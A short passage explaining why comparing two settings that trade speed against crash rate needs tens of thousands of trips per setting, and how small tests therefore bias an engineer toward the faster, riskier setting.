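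Choosing a trade-off takes even more data, because the owner has to compare crash rates instead of checking one against a limit. Suppose one setting of the weights crashes on 0.1% of trips and a slower setting on 0.05%. A test that would detect this difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 47,000 trips with each setting. The difference in speed would be obvious after a few dozen trips. An engineer who compares the settings on a small number of trips will see clearly how much time the slower one adds, but see little of the reduction in crashes. This favours the faster setting even if the engineer cares equally about speed and safety.
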